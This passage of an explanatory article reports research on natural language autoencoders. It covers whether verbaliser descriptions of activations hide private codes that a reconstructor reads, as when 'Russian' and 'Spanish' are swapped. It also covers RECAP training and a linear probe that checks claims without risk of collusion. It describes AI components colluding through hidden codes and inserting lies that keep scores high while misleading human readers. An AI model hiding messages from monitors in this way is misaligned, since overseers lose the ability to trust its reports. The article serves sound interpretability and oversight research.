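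To check that the code was private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbaliser's descriptions. For the details that carried codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims still affected the reconstruction, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

A code made of false claims would probably survive paraphrasing. If "apples" is code for a high price, a paraphrase or a French translation still mentions apples. The tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are therefore better evidence against codes in style or layout than against codes of this kind.

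Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "Russian" and "Spanish" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions will mistake one language for the other.

Denamganaï also swapped reconstructors between two released systems. The system for Qwen showed no sign of a private code, while the system for Gemma, a Google model, showed some. But descriptions from both were poor evidence for separating true statements from false ones. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list that also contained up to eight slightly altered versions. On a scale from 0 per cent (the evidence was no help) to 100 per cent (a perfect ranking), it scored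 12 per cent with the Qwen system's descriptions and about 25 per cent with the Gemma system's. With the conversation itself, it scored between 92 and 100 per cent. Private codes can't explain most of this gap. The descriptions conveyed the general subject but lost the details.

Other researchers have started to test descriptions against known facts. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, includes a test of whether the descriptions reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

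### Changing the model being explained

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward rose because the verbaliser restructured its sentences, but an independent check found no improvement. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, instead trains the model that produces the activations. While the model learns to predict text, simple linear predictors learn to read chosen facts from its activations. The training loss is

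L_text + w · L_facts,

where w is the weight on the second task. The model therefore learns to store these facts in a form that is easy to read.

In the artificial settings, this almost eliminated the problem. Newly trained verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and none of the runs developed a code. Text prediction got worse by only 0.001 nats.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The share of correct words in the descriptions rose from 6 to about 45 per cent, but the reconstruction still depended on many false words, so RECAP had not removed the codes there. Dingeto therefore recommends checking claims with a separate linear probe that reads the activation directly. Given one true and one false claim, the probe ranked the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP.

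Dingeto also tested the probe on inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These lies avoided about 87 per cent of the usual loss in score, but the probe still ranked true claims above them 95 per cent of the time. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance. The probe never trains on the verbaliser's text, so the two cannot learn to collude.

This protection covers only the facts chosen in advance. For other words, the probe was no better with RECAP than without it. Even for the chosen facts, the probe shows only what the activation contains. When Dingeto altered the stored facts, the model behaved almost the same, so it may not have been using them.
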